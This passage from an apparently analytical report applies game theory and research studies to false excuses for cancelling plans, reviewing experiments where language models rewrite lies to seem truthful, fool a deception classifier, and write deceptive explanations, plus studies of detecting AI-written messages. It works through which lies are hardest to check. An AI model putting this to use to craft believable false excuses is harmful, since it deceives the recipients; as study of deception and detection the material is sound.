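### Talk that costs nothing

The migraine message is close to what economists call cheap talk, meaning messages that are free to send and that the listener can't verify. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) explain when such talk can be informative. In their example, a company called Rayco must give a worker, Sally, either a demanding or an undemanding job. If Sally would be happier in the job that suits her ability, she has no reason to lie and Rayco can believe her. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, she will claim high ability whether or not she has it, so Rayco learns nothing from her claim.

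Someone who wants to skip dinner resembles the second Sally, since they want Sam to believe they have a migraine whether or not they do. If every liar claimed a migraine, the claim would not make Sam any more confident. In the model it does, but only because most liars send a different message, perhaps because they feel uneasy about inventing an illness.

Friends' interests usually overlap a little more than this. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analysed cases where interests partly overlap and found that the sender reports only a broad category. The closer the two sides' interests, the more the messages can convey.

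Here is a simple version. Suppose the sender's illness has a severity between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Sam wants to show exactly as much sympathy as the illness deserves, and the sender wants 0.1 more. Sam can't trust exact claims, because someone at 0.3 would claim 0.4. But two broad claims can work:

- "A bit rough" covers severities from 0 to 0.3, and Sam responds with 0.15.
- "Really ill" covers severities from 0.3 to 1, and Sam responds with 0.65.

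A sender at exactly 0.3 wants a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both responses. Anyone less ill does better with "a bit rough", and anyone more ill does better with "really ill", so nobody gains by lying. Broad wording can therefore be believable when a precise claim would not be. If the sender wanted 0.25 more sympathy than the illness deserved, no dividing line would remove the incentive to lie, and Sam would learn nothing.

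Lying usually has drawbacks for the liar. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) lists penalties after a check, the effort of falsifying information, and people's dislike of lying. The qF term covers only the penalties. A sender who dislikes lying enough to give up 0.144 to avoid it should leave out the migraine excuse and send a vague but true message, such as "I can't face going out tonight".

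In Kartik's model, almost everyone exaggerates, and listeners allow for it. This hurts people who describe their situation accurately. If everyone with a headache writes "migraine", Sam will read "headache" as "nothing much", and someone with an ordinary headache has to exaggerate to be understood. Farrell and Rabin write that people seem to lie less, and question each other less, than game theory suggests.

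### Evidence left out

A sender who has evidence and doesn't mention it can look suspicious. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who may withhold facts about a product but can't lie about them, for example because the buyer can ask for a demonstration. The buyer assumes any missing fact is unfavourable, so the salesman does best by revealing everything. Milgrom credits the economist Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

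For example, five friends are late for dinner with Sam. Their trains are running 0, 30, 60, 90 and 120 minutes late, and each friend could send Sam a screenshot of the delay.

1. If Sam assumes that anyone who sends no screenshot has an average delay of 60 minutes, the friends with delays of 90 and 120 minutes will send theirs.
2. The average delay among the other three is 30 minutes, so the friend with a 60-minute delay sends a screenshot too.
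3. The average for the last two is 15 minutes, so the friend with a 30-minute delay also sends one.
4. Only the friend whose train is on time sends nothing, and Sam can work out why.

By this logic, a liar does better to choose an excuse that normally leaves no evidence than to be vague about one that does. "Trains are a mess, can't make it" is a risky lie because Sam may wonder why someone with a phone didn't name the train. A migraine avoids this problem because a real one usually leaves nothing to show.

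Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of these. A text message usually has room for one reason, so Sam can treat it as the sender's best. If the message says "Bit tired tonight", that suggests the sender has no stronger reason, such as a migraine.

The argument weakens when Sam doesn't know what evidence the sender has. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* shows that full disclosure can break down when the listener is unsure what the speaker knows. A friend whose phone is about to die may send "trains awful, sorry" without a screenshot, and Sam can't easily tell that friend from a liar.

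### The price of checking

The model treats the chance of exposure as fixed, but it depends partly on what Sam decides to do. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets With Costly State Verification*, studied contracts in which only one person knows a fact unless someone pays to verify it. Sam faces a small version of this problem. Checking is worthwhile when:

chance that the excuse is false × value of finding out > cost of checking

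Suppose discovering a false excuse is worth 1 to Sam. Looking up a train might take time and effort worth 0.02. With a 10% chance that the excuse is false, checking has an expected value of 0.10, so Sam should look. Asking for proof of a migraine might do harm worth 0.50, mostly to the friendship. With a 20% chance that the migraine is false, asking has an expected value of only 0.20, so Sam should let it go. After months of cancellations, that chance might be 60%, so asking becomes worthwhile even though it is rude, and the same excuse may no longer be safe.

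Sam can discourage lies about trains by checking only some of the time. With the numbers above, the train is a better lie than the migraine only if the chance of exposure is below about 5%. So if Sam exposed one false train excuse in ten, a liar would do better with a migraine.

An excuse can also combine a true, checkable claim with a false, uncheckable one. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, asked how a listener who can check only one of two facts should choose which to check and whether to agree to a request. A sender can exploit such a limit by mixing the two kinds of claim. If the message says that the 5:40 is cancelled and that the sender has a migraine anyway, Sam may confirm the cancellation and then trust the rest. But the cancellation isn't evidence of a migraine, and there may have been another departure at 5:55.

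### Vague messages and precise lies in the laboratory

Nobody seems to have tested these three kinds of excuse against each other in a game with real payoffs. The closest experiment, in *Hiding an Inconvenient Truth* (Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters, 2010), compares vague messages with precise lies. Its 96 participants, mostly students, played 21 rounds of a game in pairs, changing partners each round.

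A leader and a follower each decided whether to contribute to a joint project. Only the leader knew whether the project's value was low, medium or high. The follower saw whether the leader had contributed, along with any message, before deciding. When the value was medium, both earned 90 points if both contributed and 40 if neither did, but if only the leader contributed, the follower earned 100 and the leader 30. The leader therefore had a reason to hide a medium value.

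Some leaders had to name a single value, which could be false. Others could also name several values or send a blank message. When the value was middling, they sent these messages:

| Leader's message | Had to be precise | Could be vague |
|---|---|---|
| "Middling" (true) | 28% | 28% |
| "High" (false) | 63% | 28% |
| "Middling or high" | Not available | 12% |
| Blank | Not available | 18% |

The remaining messages were mostly false claims of a low value or other vague messages. Leaders lied much less often when they could be vague, but they were no more likely to tell the exact truth. This suggests that many people who lie when they have to be precise would rather say something vague and true.

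Leaders usually announced a high value precisely, so followers should have been wary of vague messages. When a leader contributed and said "middling or high", the follower's best response was not to contribute. But followers contributed 71% of the time after that message and 79% of the time after a blank one, compared with 87% after "high". The differences were not statistically reliable. Average payoffs were also similar whether or not leaders could be vague, so leaders seem to have lost little by being vague instead of lying.

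This is some evidence that people don't treat missing information as suspiciously as Milgrom's buyer does, and that the 60% acceptance rate for the vague dinner message may be too low. But the followers could also see whether the leader had contributed, and they mostly copied that choice, whereas Sam has only the message. The players also learned the true value after each round, but they couldn't identify a liar in later rounds, so getting caught hurt a leader much less than it would hurt a friend.

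### If liars all send the same excuse

If the migraine works best, more liars should start using it, especially if a chatbot suggests it. Return to the first model and suppose that liars give up on the train and choose between the other two messages, while honest senders carry on as before:

| Liars who send the migraine message | Chance that a migraine message is true | Liar's payoff from migraine | Liar's payoff from vague |
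|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 80% | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| 51% | 70% | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 100% | 55% | 0.49 | 1.00 |

Once about half of the liars claim a migraine, that excuse no longer has an advantage. If all of them do, claiming a migraine counts against the sender, and the vague message becomes the better lie because only honest people still use it. Every message about a cancelled train is now true, so an honest person whose train was cancelled has even more reason to say so.

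If honest people also switch to the migraine-style message, perhaps because they use the same chatbot, the likelihood ratio becomes 1. Sam then learns nothing from the message and is back at 75%.

Inventing details, such as when a migraine started, used to take liars some effort. A model can now supply them effortlessly, so these details are less useful for telling honest people from liars.

Something similar has happened to job applications. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com. Before language models were widespread, workers who spent longer on a proposal tailored it better to the job, and they were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating if hired. A proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as bidding $26 less.

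The platform added an AI writing tool in April 2023. Proposals written with it averaged 11.9 on an 18-point scale of tailoring and quality, compared with 5.2 for proposals written before language models. Among the AI-written proposals, those with higher scores had taken workers less time. In the later period, a tailored proposal no longer predicted a successful job, and its value to employers had fallen to about $15.

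Employers adjusted fairly quickly. Before the tool arrived, three extra points on the scale raised an applicant's chance of being hired by 30 to 40%. Afterwards, they raised it by about 10%. But employers read many proposals for each job and find out how the work turns out, while Sam gets a few excuses a year and rarely learns which were false.

A model may also remove clues from the sender's wording. In *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, Chen and Chen (2026) had language models polish human-written messages and measured how well other programs could then judge the writers' attitudes. After one model's edits, a program kept only 42% of its ability to rank comments by hostility, but 95% of its ability to rank messages by empathy. If human readers respond similarly, polishing might hide a sender's annoyance about the dinner but leave a sincere apology recognisable.

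### Why friends may adjust slowly

Truth bias should make the migraine excuse lose its advantage more slowly. Sam won't discount migraine messages without suspecting that they have become less reliable, and a successful lie gives Sam no reason to suspect this. Readers may also be slow to consider that AI might have written a message. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) reports that people still form overly positive impressions of others from their written messages, although many people now use AI to write. Chen and Chen cite a 2026 study by Zhu and Molnar in which most recipients of a personal message did not consider that a machine might have written it until someone told them.

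Politeness slows the adjustment too, because people accept excuses they only half believe. Suppose Sam accepts any excuse that is more likely true than false. Even when every liar claims a migraine, 55% of those claims are still true, so Sam keeps accepting them.

But the same politeness makes the migraine excuse unnecessary. In the original example the vague message had a 60% chance of being true, so this more polite Sam would always accept it too. It would then be worth 1.00 and the migraine excuse 0.94, because only the migraine excuse could be exposed as false. An invented migraine is therefore most useful with someone suspicious enough to reject a vague excuse but unlikely to discover that the specific one is false.

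## How well do language models fabricate believable accounts?

The payoffs in the previous section depend on how often Sam accepts each message, and Sam might accept a lie more often if a skilled writer worded it. Nobody seems to have tested AI-written excuses on the people who would receive them, so the evidence comes from other kinds of false account. The closest test is an experiment by Kleinberg and colleagues on 505 personal stories, 243 true and 262 invented.

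### Rewriting invented stories

The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo rewrite every invented story in two ways. For a free rewrite, they asked only that the story seem truthful to people and stay about the same length. For the other version, they explained that liars tend to avoid details somebody could check, described what such details look like, and told the model to make the story seem truthful by adding only uncheckable details. They left the true stories unchanged.

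The second request is based on the same assumption as FLAKE-Bench, that ordinary readers will like the detail and won't mind that nobody can confirm it. The verifiability approach, however, treats a shortage of checkable details as a sign of lying.

One invented story was about a couple who rented a log cabin in Italy. In the free rewrite, the cabin became "charming" and the grammar improved. In the version with added details, the cabin stood by a lake in a secluded forest, and the couple found faded brochures in a drawer.

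The researchers recruited 981 people online and gave each of them ten stories, about three people per version of each story. The readers knew that some stories were true and some invented, but learned only afterwards that a model had rewritten some of them. One set of readers rated how truthful each story was, from 0 to 10. Another set used the detailedness heuristic and rated only how detailed it was. These are the average ratings for truthfulness:

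| Version of the invented stories | Invented stories | True stories | Lead of the invented stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.13 | 6.00 | 0.13 |
| Free rewrite | 6.34 | 5.88 | 0.46 |
| Uncheckable details added | 6.50 | 6.38 | 0.12 |

Readers could not tell the original lies from the truth and rated both slightly above the midpoint of the scale, so the model had very little to improve. The people who invented these stories had chosen ordinary events and described them well enough. Most people can probably do the same when they invent a migraine as an excuse.

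The free rewrites seemed more truthful to readers than the true stories did (d = −0.25, where a negative number means that the lies seemed more truthful). The rewrites were about a third shorter, so readers were not simply favoring longer stories. They may have been favoring tidy prose. The original cabin story includes the phrase "me and me wife", and the true stories probably contain similar slips. Kleinberg and colleagues didn't have the model rewrite the true stories, so some of the rewrites' advantage may come from editing that would have helped the true stories just as much.

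### No clear gain from uncheckable details

The stories with added uncheckable details got the highest rating, 6.50, but the readers who rated them gave higher ratings in general. They rated the true stories 6.38, while the readers who saw the free rewrites rated the same true stories 5.88. Relative to the true stories, the version with uncheckable details did no better than the original lies. The free rewrites outscored the true stories by about a third of a point more than the version with uncheckable details did, but the ratings vary so much that this difference could be chance.

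The experiment therefore gives no sign that adding uncheckable details makes a lie more believable than letting the model write freely. It can't show whether checkable details, such as the name of the cabin's owner or the date of the booking, would have done better or worse, because no group read a version with them added. The two rewrites also differed in length as well as in the kind of detail.

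GPT-4-turbo may not have followed its instructions closely, either. In another story, the writer takes in a friend who has been kicked out of her house, and the model added that this happened on "a stormy night". The detail is vivid, but anyone who knows the date and the town can look up the weather. A model that makes the same mistake in an excuse might blame a storm for the cancelled dinner, even though Sam lives three streets away and would know whether there had been one.

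These readers could not check anything about an anonymous stranger's holiday, so checkable details would have been no riskier for a liar than uncheckable ones. The experiment therefore tests only whether uncheckable details make an account more believable, not whether they help a liar avoid being caught, which is the main reason a liar would choose them.

Readers who look up the study should be careful with its effect sizes. The preprint's table prints d = −0.22 for the truthfulness of the stories with uncheckable details, which would put them almost level with the free rewrites. The averages and standard deviations in the same row give a much smaller figure:

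d = (6.38 − 6.50) / 1.61 ≈ −0.07

The table lists 0.09 for the ratings of detail, but the averages in the same table give about 0.23. It is safer to rely on the averages, because they are consistent with the −0.07 reported for a rewrite aimed at people in the abstract of the published article by Kleinberg and colleagues.

### Rewrites aimed at readers who look for detail

In a second experiment, Kleinberg and colleagues used GPT-4o, a newer model, and told it more about the audience. For one set of rewrites, they explained that the readers would take detail as a sign of truth. For the other, they asked the model to fool a computer program that classified stories by the words in them, and listed the words that mattered most to it. All 302 new readers rated only how detailed the stories were. The table puts their ratings beside those from the first experiment:

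| Version of the invented stories | Average length in words | Detail, invented | Detail, true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 275 | 6.23 | 6.73 |
| Free rewrite | 206 | 6.55 | 6.86 |
| Uncheckable details added | 263 | 5.99 | 6.37 |
| Aimed at readers | 242 | 6.93 | 6.87 |
| Aimed at the program | 215 | 6.53 | 7.07 |

When the model was instructed to fool the program, readers still found the true stories more detailed than the false ones (d = 0.36). When it was instructed, in a couple of sentences, to fool readers instead, that difference disappeared (d = −0.04), and readers could no longer tell true stories from false ones.

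The rewrites aimed at readers seemed as detailed as the true stories, even though they were about a third shorter (the true stories averaged around 360 words). They also used rarer words than the rewrites aimed at the program. The extra detail did not make the stories less plausible. A separate group of 244 people rated how realistically each story followed from a short summary of the event, and gave the rewrites aimed at readers 3.83 out of 5, compared with 3.89 for the original lies.

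By contrast, the earlier request for uncheckable details does not seem to have made the stories look more detailed. Readers of those stories gave them the lowest detail ratings of all, but they also rated the true stories lower than any other group of readers did.

The 302 readers applied a rule that works against ordinary liars, and the model had learned to satisfy that rule. They were not asked whether they believed the stories. The result is therefore relevant to an investigator who counts details, but Sam reads a text in the ordinary way, so the truthfulness ratings from the first experiment are a better guide to how Sam would judge a story.

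### A 2026 comparison with human writers

In a follow-up, the same research group tested whether people or a language model are better at this kind of rewriting (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026, *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*). People and Llama 3.3, a model Meta released in 2024, rewrote stories from the same collection to fool a program trained to separate true stories from invented ones. They had up to ten attempts per story and saw the program's verdict after each one.

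Llama 3.3 got the program to accept 90.6% of the lies as true, compared with 52.7% for the human writers. When the task was to make true stories look like lies, the model succeeded with only 4.2% of them, compared with 52.2% for people. People changed a story's features to suit the task, for example by adding words about thinking when they wanted it to seem false. The model added sensory detail and used fewer words about thinking in both tasks, which made every story look more truthful by the same measures.

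Paraphrasing can make a lie look true even when the model isn't trying to deceive. Pfründer and colleagues repeated the test with a plain request to paraphrase that didn't mention lying. After one paraphrase, the program classified 35.4% of the lies as true, compared with 53.8% after the first attempt when the model was trying to deceive. The researchers had picked stories that the program classified with high confidence, so its confidence in some of them might have dropped after any change. Still, a user who writes a false excuse and asks a chatbot only to fix the wording may get back something that looks more honest, at least to a program.

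No human readers judged whether these rewrites were truthful, so the 90.6% doesn't estimate how many lies would fool Sam. Llama 3.3 is also an old model now, though it did better in a preliminary trial than two newer open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3. Nobody appears to have repeated the test with human readers and one of the leading models of 2026. Such a model might not do much better, since readers in the earlier experiment already believed invented stories as readily as true ones.

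### Adding a reason to a false claim

An excuse also has to explain something, and models are good at writing plausible explanations for false claims. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked 589 people to rate 20 statements each, either news headlines or trivia, from definitely false to definitely true. Participants could change their ratings after seeing feedback from an AI system. Some saw only a verdict of true or false, while others also saw an explanation. The feedback was honest for some statements and deceptive for others.

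False verdicts changed people's beliefs more when they came with an explanation. Deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones, and a habit of careful thinking did not reliably protect people. In one of the study's examples, an AI assistant defends the claim that vaccine production is the leading cause of the climate crisis. It names two laboratory processes that manufacturers do use, but falsely blames them for large emissions. The accurate technical terms make the false conclusion seem supported, much as a real train cancellation can make an invented migraine more believable.

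Danry and colleagues also found that explanations were less credible when the reasons did not support the conclusion. Sam needs no evidence to apply this test to an excuse. For example, "The trains are terrible tonight" doesn't explain why someone who lives around the corner can't come to dinner, even if it's true.

More recently, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reported the finding stated in its title. Both studies concern public questions on which people may expect a machine to know more than they do. Sam can assume the sender knows about their own head, but has reason to suspect that they might be lying. The studies therefore support the general point that giving a reason makes a false claim more believable, but the size of the effect may be different for excuses.

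### Justifying what was already plausible

More explanation can also make a claim less convincing. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, took 100 everyday questions, each with one sensible answer and one poor one. For example, where might someone without a car listen to talk radio in private? A sensible answer is the bedroom. GPT-4o wrote a short argument for each answer and another against it, and people rated how plausible the answers were on a scale from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The researchers compared these ratings with ones that other people had given without seeing any argument:

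| Answer | Change after an argument for it | Change after an argument against it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible, social situations | −0.26 | −1.39 |
| Sensible, general knowledge | −0.44 | −1.08 |
| Poor, social situations | +0.47 | −0.49 |
| Poor, general knowledge | +0.45 | −0.45 |

Arguments in favour raised the ratings of poor answers by about half a point and lowered those of sensible ones. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues that something obvious is plausible, listeners infer that it is only plausible. "I have a migraine" is already a sensible reason to miss dinner. If the model adds that migraines often come on without warning and that restaurant lighting can make them worse, the recipient may start to wonder why the sender is arguing for it.

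The poor answers rose to only about 2.8, just below the point on the scale labelled "plausible". A good argument may make a strange excuse slightly more believable, but a more ordinary excuse would be believable without one.

The arguments against the sensible answers had much larger effects than any argument in favour. If this holds for excuses, a mutual friend's remark that the sender looked fine at four o'clock could reduce belief in the excuse more than careful wording can increase it. The effect could be even larger because the friend would be supplying real evidence, whereas GPT-4o only described circumstances that might apply.

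Palta and colleagues also had 17 language models rate the same answers. Unlike people, the models rated the sensible answers as more plausible after reading an argument for them, by an average of 0.25 to 0.42 points. A model judge may therefore give higher scores to the kind of justification that makes a human reader less sure. This is another reason to doubt that GPT-4o's scores in FLAKE-Bench match how real recipients would react.

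### Knowing who could see through the lie

To choose a detail that Sam can't check, a model has to work out what Sam could find out. *TactfulToM* (Liu, Pretty and colleagues, 2025) tested something close to this skill with 100 conversations in which a character tells a white lie. In one scenario, a character turns down an invitation by claiming to have a reservation that evening. The person who invited them hears only the lie. An accomplice may know the whole story, and another character may know the truth without having heard the lie.

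The researchers also varied how easily the lie could be proved false. In the easiest version, the conversation shows that there is no reservation. In a harder version, it shows only that the character hasn't decided what to do tonight, which casts doubt on the reservation without ruling it out. In the hardest version, the true situation never comes up, and the model has to infer the lie from the character's wish to decline politely.

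The questions covered whether the statement was true, why the character had said it, and which other characters knew enough to recognise the lie. All nine models did much worse than people. They could often keep track of what each character knew but failed to use that information to understand the lie. Step-by-step reasoning did not consistently help.

GPT-4o is the clearest example of the gap between writing and understanding. Liu and colleagues used it to write the conversations, but they thought its understanding of white lies was limited, so they gave it the motive, the lie and the truth one step at a time and picked the best of several drafts. When they later tested nine models on the questions, GPT-4o was among the best but still did much worse than people. A model can apparently write a convincing white lie from someone else's plan without being able to work out who would believe it.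 The FLAKE-Bench message that told a fiancée about a sick grandmother looks like a failure of this kind.

All nine models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may have closed much of the gap. The conversations also averaged more than 30 turns, which makes them harder to follow than a request to cancel dinner. But even a model that reasons better can't account for facts the user leaves out, such as Sam working in the same building.

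Models often invent details to fill such gaps. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) compared an AI-written autobiography with records of the life it described. The records did not confirm 96.7% of the entries, which models had written in July and August 2025. When the audit tested current models from two companies without giving them any records, every sampled day failed. A failed check does not prove that a scene is false, because the records neither supported nor contradicted 29.5% of the entries, and models did most of the labelling. Still, a user who types only "get me out of dinner" may well receive a detailed account of an afternoon that never happened, which they then have to remember and defend.

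### From a long story to a two-line text

The stories in the first experiment by Kleinberg and colleagues averaged 278 words, about 20 times as many as the dinner message about the migraine. In a message that short, a model can do little to add sensory detail or tidy the prose, and a human liar has few chances to give themselves away, so fluent writing should give the model less of an advantage.

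The nearest evidence on short messages comes from tweets. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* describes an experiment by Spitale and colleagues, who showed 697 people true and false tweets written by real users or by GPT-3, a much older model. People were slightly better at recognising false tweets written by humans (scoring 0.92) than those written by GPT-3 (0.89). *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* warns against concluding from this that AI is more persuasive in every setting.

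Most people could spot the false tweets because they knew something about the subject, such as whether vaccines are safe. Sam, by contrast, can judge the sender's claim of a migraine only from the message. A false claim of a migraine is therefore likely to be believed more often than a false tweet, whether a person or a model writes it, which leaves a model even less room to make the excuse more believable.

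Kleinberg et al. and Pfründer et al. also gave their models a finished lie to improve. A person had already thought of the cabin in Italy, working from a summary of somebody's real trip, so the event was plausible from the start. When a user asks only for an excuse to get out of dinner, the model must also choose the event, and in a 14-word message that choice matters more than the wording. The rewriting experiments did not test how well models choose an event.

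## Can the recipient tell?

Sam can discover that the migraine used to cancel dinner never happened, that a language model wrote the message, or both. Neither discovery implies the other, because people can write lies without help, and someone with a real migraine has a good reason to have a chatbot write for them.

Even when an excuse is true, the sender can be harmed if the recipient finds out that a model wrote the message. The message explains why the sender isn't coming, but it also gives Sam some evidence that the sender cares, because they took the trouble to write it. If a chatbot wrote it, the migraine may still be real, but the apology is much weaker evidence that the sender cares. Sam may also wonder whether the chatbot chose the reason as well as the words.

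### Few people suspect a model

For *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Jiaqi Zhu and Andras Molnar asked 647 people in the United States to imagine getting an email from someone called Alex. It was a thank-you from a close friend, an application for a nanny job, a cover letter or feedback from a colleague, and ChatGPT had written all four. Readers then rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity and trustworthiness. The table shows their overall impressions, where zero is roughly the average for the whole study:

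| What the researchers told readers | Impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Nothing about who wrote it | 0.43 |
| Alex wrote every word | 0.39 |
| It could be either | 0.13 |
| AI wrote all of it | −0.94 |

Readers who knew that AI had written the email thought far worse of Alex than those who believed Alex had written it (d = 1.69). Readers with no information about who wrote it, like most people opening a message, judged Alex as if no AI had been involved.

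Mentioning AI made readers warier, but only a little. If people weigh the two possibilities by how likely they think each one is, the ratings imply how likely they thought it was that AI wrote the email:

(0.13 − 0.39) / (−0.94 − 0.39) ≈ 0.20

Yet 46% of the same people had used AI to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. They guessed that 42% of the public had ever done this, but that only 34% of the people close to them had. Sam may therefore be slower to suspect a friend than a stranger.

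Zhu and Molnar collected these answers in November 2024, and people may have grown more suspicious since. But using AI doesn't seem to make people suspicious on its own. Molnar reports in The Conversation that, across two experiments with more than 1,300 people, those who used AI at least every other day were no more sceptical by default than those who never did. Setionago (2026) describes research in which people expected others to use AI help more often than they would themselves. They may not think of this general belief when a friend texts them.

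Even a suspicious reader has little evidence to judge by. Zhu and Molnar cite several studies in which people could not reliably tell AI-written text from human writing. The emails in their own study averaged 232 words, and a two-line text offers far fewer clues.

### What people think of the sender

In *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, Claessens, Veitch and Everett (2025) ran six studies with 3,935 British participants on how people see those who hand tasks to AI. The judgements were generally negative, and most negative for personal tasks such as love letters, apologies and wedding vows, according to a University of Kent summary. Computer code and schedules drew much less criticism. Participants saw people who used AI for personal messages as lazier, less caring and less trustworthy, even if those people finished the task themselves, gave good reasons for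 using AI and were open about it.

In *Is it OK to have AI text your boyfriend?* (2026), an Associated Press article published by ABC News, Claessens explained this by saying that people want others to put effort into a relationship because it shows that they are invested in it. He and the artist Olivia Tai made exceptions for people who don't share a first language with their partner and people with learning disabilities such as dyslexia.

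Zhu and Molnar summarise a 2023 experiment by Glikson and Asscher in which people found an apology less sincere, and were less willing to forgive, if the writer had used AI. The effect was smaller when AI had only translated the text or corrected its grammar.

Nobody seems to have tested this with excuses for cancelling plans, and people might not mind much if a short one is AI-written. *Psychology shows why using AI for Valentine's Day could be disastrous* (Givi, Kirk and Hass, 2026) mentions research on companies that used AI to write to people. Readers reacted worst when they expected personal effort, such as sympathy after a tragedy, and much more mildly to routine announcements. By the same logic, an AI-written "can't make it tonight, sorry" should do the sender little harm and an AI-written paragraph of remorse about missing Sam's birthday should do more, though the FLAKE-Bench judge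 had instructions to reward remorse.

Admitting to using AI seems to be better than getting caught, though worse than writing the message oneself. Setionago reports that people viewed open use of AI more favourably than secret use when they compared the two directly. People may also judge others' use of AI more harshly than their own. PsyPost describes a survey in which workers called a manager's largely AI-written message lazy, insincere or dishonest, but saw their own use of AI differently.

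Hass (2026), in *Greed, Guilt, and Generative AI*, ran five experiments on heartfelt messages and found that senders felt guilty about using AI because it seemed dishonest. According to Givi and colleagues, using a preprinted greeting card caused no guilt, but secretly having a friend write the message caused as much as using AI did. The guilt was stronger when the recipient was a close friend rather than an acquaintance. Participants only imagined these situations, and the messages, such as birthday wishes and love letters, made no false claims about events. Someone who uses a chatbot to report a real migraine might therefore feel dishonest even though the excuse is true.

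### Nearly identical apologies at Illinois

Sam has only one message to judge, but a lecturer or manager may get dozens on the same subject and notice what they have in common.

In autumn 2025, Karle Flanagan and Wade Fagen-Ulmschneider, who teach an introductory data science course at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, discovered that students had been registering as present at lectures they had skipped. According to Particle.news' *Illinois Professors Go Viral After Students Use AI to Write Identical Apologies*, the evidence came from server logs, including the students' internet addresses and how often they had refreshed the page.

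The professors asked about 100 students to explain themselves. An Ars Technica report quoted by the blog ayjay (2025) says the apologies moved the professors at first, until they saw that 80% were almost identically worded and looked AI-generated. Flanagan told The New York Times (Vigdor and Ziegler, 2025) that as one student after another wrote to "sincerely apologize", it "became a little less sincere". The professors showed the emails on a screen during a lecture on 17 October. The students received warnings but no further discipline.

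The logs exposed the false attendance, and only the wording suggested that AI had written the emails. In them, the students were apologizing for something they had really done, not making false excuses. Some may have been sincere, but their apologies lost value because they resembled everyone else's.

In The Daily Illini (2025), a student who had taken the course objected that nobody had proved the students used AI. The columnist noted that the published picture of the emails was cropped, and that the visible emails had different greetings and styles despite the shared phrase. The course is popular with business students, who also take a class that teaches them to sound "professional" with stock phrases.

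The objection is partly convincing, because "I sincerely apologize" is an ordinary phrase and the students may have copied one another. Close similarity throughout 80% of the emails would be much stronger evidence than one shared phrase, but the accounts disagree about which the professors saw.

Repetition can also show that AI wrote some of the messages without showing which ones. The columnist guesses that about half of the students used AI. Suppose 50 out of 100 students did, all 50 of their emails contain the phrase, and 30 of the other 50 students use it too. The professors would then see 80 matching emails, including 30 that students wrote themselves.

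Models repeat reasons as well as phrases. In FLAKE-Bench, o1-mini gave "an unexpected family obligation" as the excuse again and again. A manager whose staff all used that model might see this excuse several times in a month, but the staff wouldn't notice because each of them would see only one message.

### Student excuses before chatbots

People gave the same few excuses long before chatbots, so a familiar excuse is weak evidence of AI. Faculty Focus summarises a 2014 study in which Carmichael and Krueger asked 319 students to imagine that an assignment was due in an hour and was less than half finished because they had started it the night before. Only 39% said they would tell the instructor the truth. The rest said they would make up an excuse, most often a family emergency, a technology problem or an illness.

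All three excuses are normally beyond the student's control, as attribution theory would predict, and an instructor would struggle to disprove them. The students also expected them to work better than admitting that they hadn't understood the assignment. They were as willing to lie about an assignment worth 5% of the grade as about one worth 40%. But they were answering a hypothetical question, so the other 61% is not an estimate of how many real excuses are false.

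About half of the students preferred to make the request by email, often because they were afraid of blushing or otherwise giving themselves away. A chatbot could help with that fear only by improving the wording, which seems to have worried them less than how they would look in person.

### Models that read excuses

A model may also read the message before the recipient does. Microsoft's Outlook, the email program at Illinois, already has an AI button that summarises messages, and an employer or university could use a model to flag suspicious excuses. The evidence suggests that the model would make many mistakes.

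Miah, Anika and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, tested three models on courtroom statements, hotel reviews and recordings of people describing somebody they liked or disliked. When the models explained their verdicts, they often treated specific detail as a sign of truth and vagueness as a sign of lying. The researchers looked closely at 86 hotel reviews where one of the models, Llama 3.1, had mentioned detail:

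| Llama 3.1's reason | Its verdict | Reviews | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little specific detail | Deceptive | 67 | 13 |
| Specific detail | Truthful | 19 | 7 |

The rule worked fairly well overall, but more than a third of the reviews that Llama labeled genuine because they were detailed were fake. The rule did much worse on the descriptions of people. Llama labeled 16 of these deceptive because they were vague, but 11 were true. One speaker said that friends stopped seeing someone because of "that whole reason" but didn't explain the reason. People often talk like this, and the excuse "something came up" is vague in the same way.

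Even after seeing some labelled examples, the three models judged only 55 to 57% of the descriptions correctly, close to the 54% that people usually manage. The models gave each verdict before explaining it, so their explanations may not show how they reached it.

David Markowitz of Michigan State University and his colleagues found that Google's gemini-1.5-flash leaned strongly towards suspicion when judging recordings of people. In one of their 12 experiments, it correctly identified 85.8% of the lies but only 19.5% of the truths, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Can Spot Lies, But Not as Well as Humans Can*. The study's more than 19,000 "AI participants" were all the same model playing different personas.

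A reader this suspicious would be nearly useless for screening excuses. Suppose 100 people cancel and 75 have a genuine reason, as in the model of Sam's beliefs earlier in this report. The AI reader would flag about 60 of the honest people and 21 of the 25 liars. Of the people it flagged, 26% would be lying, compared with 25% of everyone who cancelled.

How often the model judged people to be lying depended on the setting. In cheating interrogations, it judged more than three-quarters of them to be lying. When people talked about their feelings towards friends, it leaned towards judging them truthful, as humans do, and reached its highest accuracy, 57.7%.

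### False claims with good evidence

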